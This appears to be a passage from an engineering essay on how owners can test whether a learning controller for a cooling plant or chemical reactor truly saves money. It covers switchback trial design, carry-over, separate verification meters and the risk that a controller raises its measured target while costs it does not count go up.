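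A statistically significant result can still overstate the saving. If the controller's true saving is 1%, the 126-day trial will give a significant result about 15% of the time, and the estimated saving in those cases will average 2.7%. This is another example of the optimiser's curse, because estimates are selected for being significant. Owners should therefore ask for the full range of savings that fits the data, and for the results of any earlier trials that failed.

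Stopping a trial as soon as the result looks good makes a false positive more likely, because each extra look at the data is another chance to get a good result by luck. The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes a trial in a Chicago building that avoided this by setting its stopping criteria in advance and using a statistical test designed for repeated looks.

### Correlated days

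Warm days tend to follow warm days, and a batch of poor feed can last a week. Suppose the correlation between two days' deviations from normal is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each extra day between them. If the plant switches controllers once a week, weekly averages have a standard deviation of about 3.5%, and the trial needs about 22 weeks with each controller. An analyst who assumed that days were independent would stop after nine weeks with each. If the two controllers were identical, that analyst would still report a significant difference about 21% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

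Correlation can also help if the plant pairs neighbouring days, runs one controller on each, and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. Comparing the two days in each pair then removes most of the effect of slow changes. With the same correlation of 0.5, about 32 pairs, or 64 days, are enough.

More frequent readings cannot replace more switches. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that these trials can produce many observations but few independent assignments. In a randomisation test, the analyst lists every way the coin tosses could have fallen and counts how many would have produced a difference at least as large as the real one. With five pairs of weeks, there are only 32 possibilities. Even if the controller does better in every pair, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, so the result cannot be significant at the 5% level. A sixth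 pair would make significance possible.

### Carry-over from one day to the next

Pipes, walls and stored liquids take time to respond, so part of each day's result comes from the previous day's controller. Suppose a coin toss picks the controller each midnight, and energy use approaches its new level exponentially, with about 63% of the change complete after six hours. A true saving of 3% would then appear as about 2.3%. Discarding the first twelve hours of every day raises the estimate to 2.8%, but the trial then covers only afternoons and evenings. Varying the handover time would let it cover the other hours too.

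Hu and Wager calculate how much discarding these early readings, known as burn-in, reduces a trial's error. Without burn-in, the error of a standard switchback shrinks only with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes eight times as long. With well-chosen burn-in, it takes a little more than four times as long. Their result assumes that the effects of past actions fade exponentially, as heat left in pipes may, and excludes effects that accumulate or persist, such as catalyst wear.

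Burn-in can also favour a controller that shifts energy use to the next day. Suppose a building normally uses 100 units of cooling energy a day, spread evenly over the hours. The controller saves two units each evening by letting the building warm up, and whichever controller runs the next morning uses two extra units to cool it again. Total energy use is unchanged, but in a trial with random daily switching the controller appears to save 2%. If the analyst discards the mornings as burn-in, the apparent saving rises to 4%, because the remaining data include the evening saving but not the extra morning cooling. The owner can correct for this by measuring the change in stored heat at every handover. Weekly blocks would also reduce the false saving to about 0.3%.

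Longer blocks reduce carry-over but leave fewer random assignments. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) derives the bias and the average squared error of any switching schedule from assumptions about how carry-over fades and how errors are correlated over time. If nobody knows how long carry-over lasts, *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of smaller switchback trials to find out.

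### Weather, feed and a fair opponent

Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* that two heating and cooling controllers never face the same conditions, because weather and occupancy vary so much. Running the controllers in random order removes the bias on average, and adjusting for conditions reduces the remaining noise. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each change of controller, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. If such an adjustment cut the daily variation from 6% to 3%, a trial to detect a 3% saving would need only 16 days with each controller.

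At a reactor, the equivalent is to run both controllers on every batch of feed. The analyst should choose what to adjust for before seeing the results, and should not adjust for anything the controller can damage. For example, comparing only days with equally active catalyst would hide a controller's effect on the catalyst.

Hu and Wager note that an experiment in December does not establish the effect in July. In one of Luo and colleagues' trials, savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had more spare capacity and the controller had more choices.

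The comparison with the old practice also has to be fair. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) recommends repairing and retuning the existing system first, since the new controller may otherwise get credit for savings available in simpler ways. If freeing a stuck valve saves 2%, both controllers should have that benefit before the trial starts. Luo and colleagues tuned the rule-based controller first, which makes their savings more convincing. The 2024 paper also cites a survey of home heating and cooling in which studies that used a modelled baseline reported consistently higher savings than those that ran a real one.

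Results go out of date as equipment ages and software changes. During the trial, Luo and colleagues' controller kept learning and its engineers fixed bugs. An owner can keep checking the saving by running the old practice on one day in ten, chosen at random. After a year, this would give an estimate about as precise as the original 126-day trial's, but the owner would forgo a tenth of the saving.

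### Why a good trial is weak evidence about rare damage

Suppose the controller runs for 63 days without a damaging event. If the chance of an event is p each day, and the days are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁶³. This falls to 5% when p is 4.6%. A common shortcut, three divided by the number of days, gives 4.8%. So at 95% confidence, the trial cannot rule out a damaging event about every three weeks.

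The owner needs a much lower risk than that. Suppose a reactor controller earns an extra €200 an hour, or €4,800 a day, and a damaging event costs €5 million. The controller loses money on average if the daily chance of an event is above about 0.1%. The trial's upper bound is fifty times higher. It would take more than eight years without an event to show by experience alone that the risk is low enough.

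Evidence about rare damage has to come from other sources, such as the equipment's design, tests of an independent shutdown system, and measurements that change before anything breaks.

Switching controllers daily works well for measuring energy or yield, but poorly for slow wear, because both controllers wear the same catalyst and a single day's wear is usually too small to measure. To compare wear, an owner needs to run each controller for a long block with an inspection at each end, or run the two side by side on similar reactors.

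### Measurements outside the controller's objective

A switchback trial can correctly confirm a gain in the proxy even while the owner loses money. The checks below test for ways this could happen.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Energy meter that does not feed the controller | Influence on the controller's own meter, or drift in it | Energy use moved to equipment outside the meter's boundary |
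| Mass balance | An inflated yield reading, or material building up in the plant | A build-up smaller than the meters' combined error |
| Energy balance | A false temperature or flow, or heat left for the next day | Damage that uses no energy |
| Laboratory samples at unannounced times | A change in the analyser's sample, or good results only at test times | Anything the laboratory does not test for |
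| Vibration, wall thickness, catalyst activity and number of equipment starts | An unmeasured part wearing out, or a cost postponed | Damage with no early signs |
| Weight of off-specification product | Yield gained at the expense of quality, or swings hidden by an average | Faults that customers find months later |

A simple mass balance can reveal measurement errors. Suppose 1,000 kg of feed enters the reactor each hour. According to the analyser and flow meters, 840 kg leaves as product, 100 kg as unreacted feed and 90 kg as by-product. These add up to 1,030 kg, so at least one measurement is wrong. If each flow has an independent error of about 1%, the mismatch has a standard deviation of about 13 kg, so a gap of 30 kg is worth investigating. But the same balance could not detect 0.1 kg of carbon settling on the catalyst each hour.

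The boundary of the measurement matters as much as its accuracy. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes trials that control a few zones of a larger building and do not account for heat flowing to or from the rest. If the test rooms are warmer than the adjacent rooms in summer, heat flows through the walls and the cooling in the adjacent rooms removes it. Part of the saving measured in the test rooms is then offset by extra energy use in the adjacent rooms. The paper proposes a correction based on zone temperatures.

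Extra measurements help less if they share a weakness. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of schools that test more subjects when pupils cheat on all the tests. Similarly, two analysers on the same cooled sample line would both be affected by any error the line introduces. Manheim also recommends imagining how someone could game a measure before adopting it. Operators and maintenance staff at a plant could do this in an afternoon by asking how they would raise the yield reading if that were their only goal.

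### Six conditions for trust

Taken together, the theory and the plant records suggest six conditions that a controller should meet before an owner relies on it.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Omitted costs are small or limited within the permitted range | Estimate each omitted cost at the edges of the range, and compare its increase with the largest possible gain in the proxy |
| The controller stays where someone has checked the proxy | Compare its settings, singly and in combination, with those at which engineers have measured both the proxy and the owner's real costs |
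| Noise is small beside the differences the controller pursues | Repeat the readings at fixed settings, and allow a move only if the gain is at least twice its standard error |
| The controller cannot influence the sensor | Give the sensor a known sample while moving every set point that the controller can reach |
| Held-out measurements confirm the gain | Run a switchback trial, and calculate the gain from meters and samples that the controller never uses |
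| Someone detects damage while it is reversible | Add the time between checks to the time needed to respond, and compare the total with the time that damage takes to become permanent |

A long record may still fail the second condition, because it may cover very few settings. Luo and colleagues had most of a year's data from the old controller, but its fixed rules had kept many settings almost constant. Their early models predicted energy use accurately, but the predictions did not depend on the settings at all. The engineers found this by changing one setting at a time in the model and checking the predicted effect against their knowledge of the plant.

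For the third condition, if an analyser has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the plant needs 32 independent readings at each of two settings for a one-point difference between them to equal two standard errors.

### A cooling plant

The commercial cooling plants in Luo and colleagues' trials come close to meeting all six conditions. The objective omits the fans' energy, the occupants' comfort and wear on the chillers. Limits on water temperature and on how often a chiller may start keep discomfort and wear fairly low, and a meter on the fans would show whether the controller had shifted energy use to them. Writing the limits was still hard. The controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on its readings, and some combinations left it with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily recognise a violation but could not list every limit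 in advance.

The trials missed the hottest weeks, so an owner should test the controller again in summer before relying on it then. Noise is unlikely to be a problem. With about 45 days in each group and a daily variation of 6%, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points, and a 9% saving would be about seven times that.

At one point, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the reading on the pipe to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. It was useful if the pipe's thermometer was right, but if the chiller's was right, the water was 2 °F too warm. A third, independent thermometer would show which was right.

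Damage is usually reversible. The thermometers register warm water quickly, and the plant automatically returned to its old rules if the controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. An owner would have good reason to trust this controller given a fan meter, a separate check on water temperature and a summer trial.

### A reactor

The yield-maximising reactor described at the start fails most of the tests if its controller is allowed to go up to 360 °C. The higher temperature raises measured yield by €200 an hour, but it also raises catalyst wear by €500 an hour. The plant's records stop at 350 °C, so nobody has checked the proxy at 360 °C. If the controller can also cool the analyser's sample line, it can influence its own sensor. To test for that, an engineer would have to put a sample of known composition, containing the heavy by-product, into the line at the reactor end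 and then vary the line's temperature.

A yield trial would make this controller look excellent because it wouldn't measure the loss of value in the catalyst. At 340 °C, the catalyst loses €300 of value an hour and lasts two years, so it is worth about €5.3 million. At 360 °C, it loses €800 an hour and lasts only nine months. A trial with 63 days at each temperature would use up about 32% of the catalyst's life, compared with 17% if the reactor had stayed at 340 °C. Testing the catalyst's activity before and after the trial could reveal this if activity declines steadily. If the catalyst instead works normally until its grains fuse, the test would come too late, and the damage would be permanent.

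The owner can fix much of this. Adding a charge for wear to the objective would keep the controller from choosing 360 °C. The charge need not be accurate, as long as the extra cost exceeds €200 an hour. The sample line should have its own fixed temperature control. A separate shutdown system has to handle overheating, because a reactor can run away much faster than a laboratory can analyse a sample. The controller should not be allowed to raise the temperature until these changes are in place.

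### When a simpler controller is better

If the owner cannot limit an omitted cost, protect the sensor or detect damage in time, an ordinary control loop at a conservative set point is the better choice. For this reactor, that could mean holding 340 °C and letting the optimiser adjust only settings with small, well-understood side effects. The owner gives up some yield, but the loop does not search for settings that raise yield without raising profit.

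Simplicity can also save money. For a cooling plant with an energy bill of €400,000 a year, a 3% saving is worth €12,000 a year. The sensors, the trial and a specialist to maintain the software could easily cost more than that. EVO's draft protocol advises keeping the cost of measurement small compared with the value of the savings.

Before buying a complex controller, an owner should find out how much of its gain a simple rule can capture. Luo and colleagues' controller reduced the plant's total power use partly by running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water. The old rules had kept that water's set point constant. An engineer could write a rule that varies the set point with the weather and test it as a third option in the switchback. If the rule saves 8% and the learning controller saves 9%, the owner is paying the extra cost of the learning controller for one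 more percentage point, and detecting a difference that small would take about 565 days with each controller.
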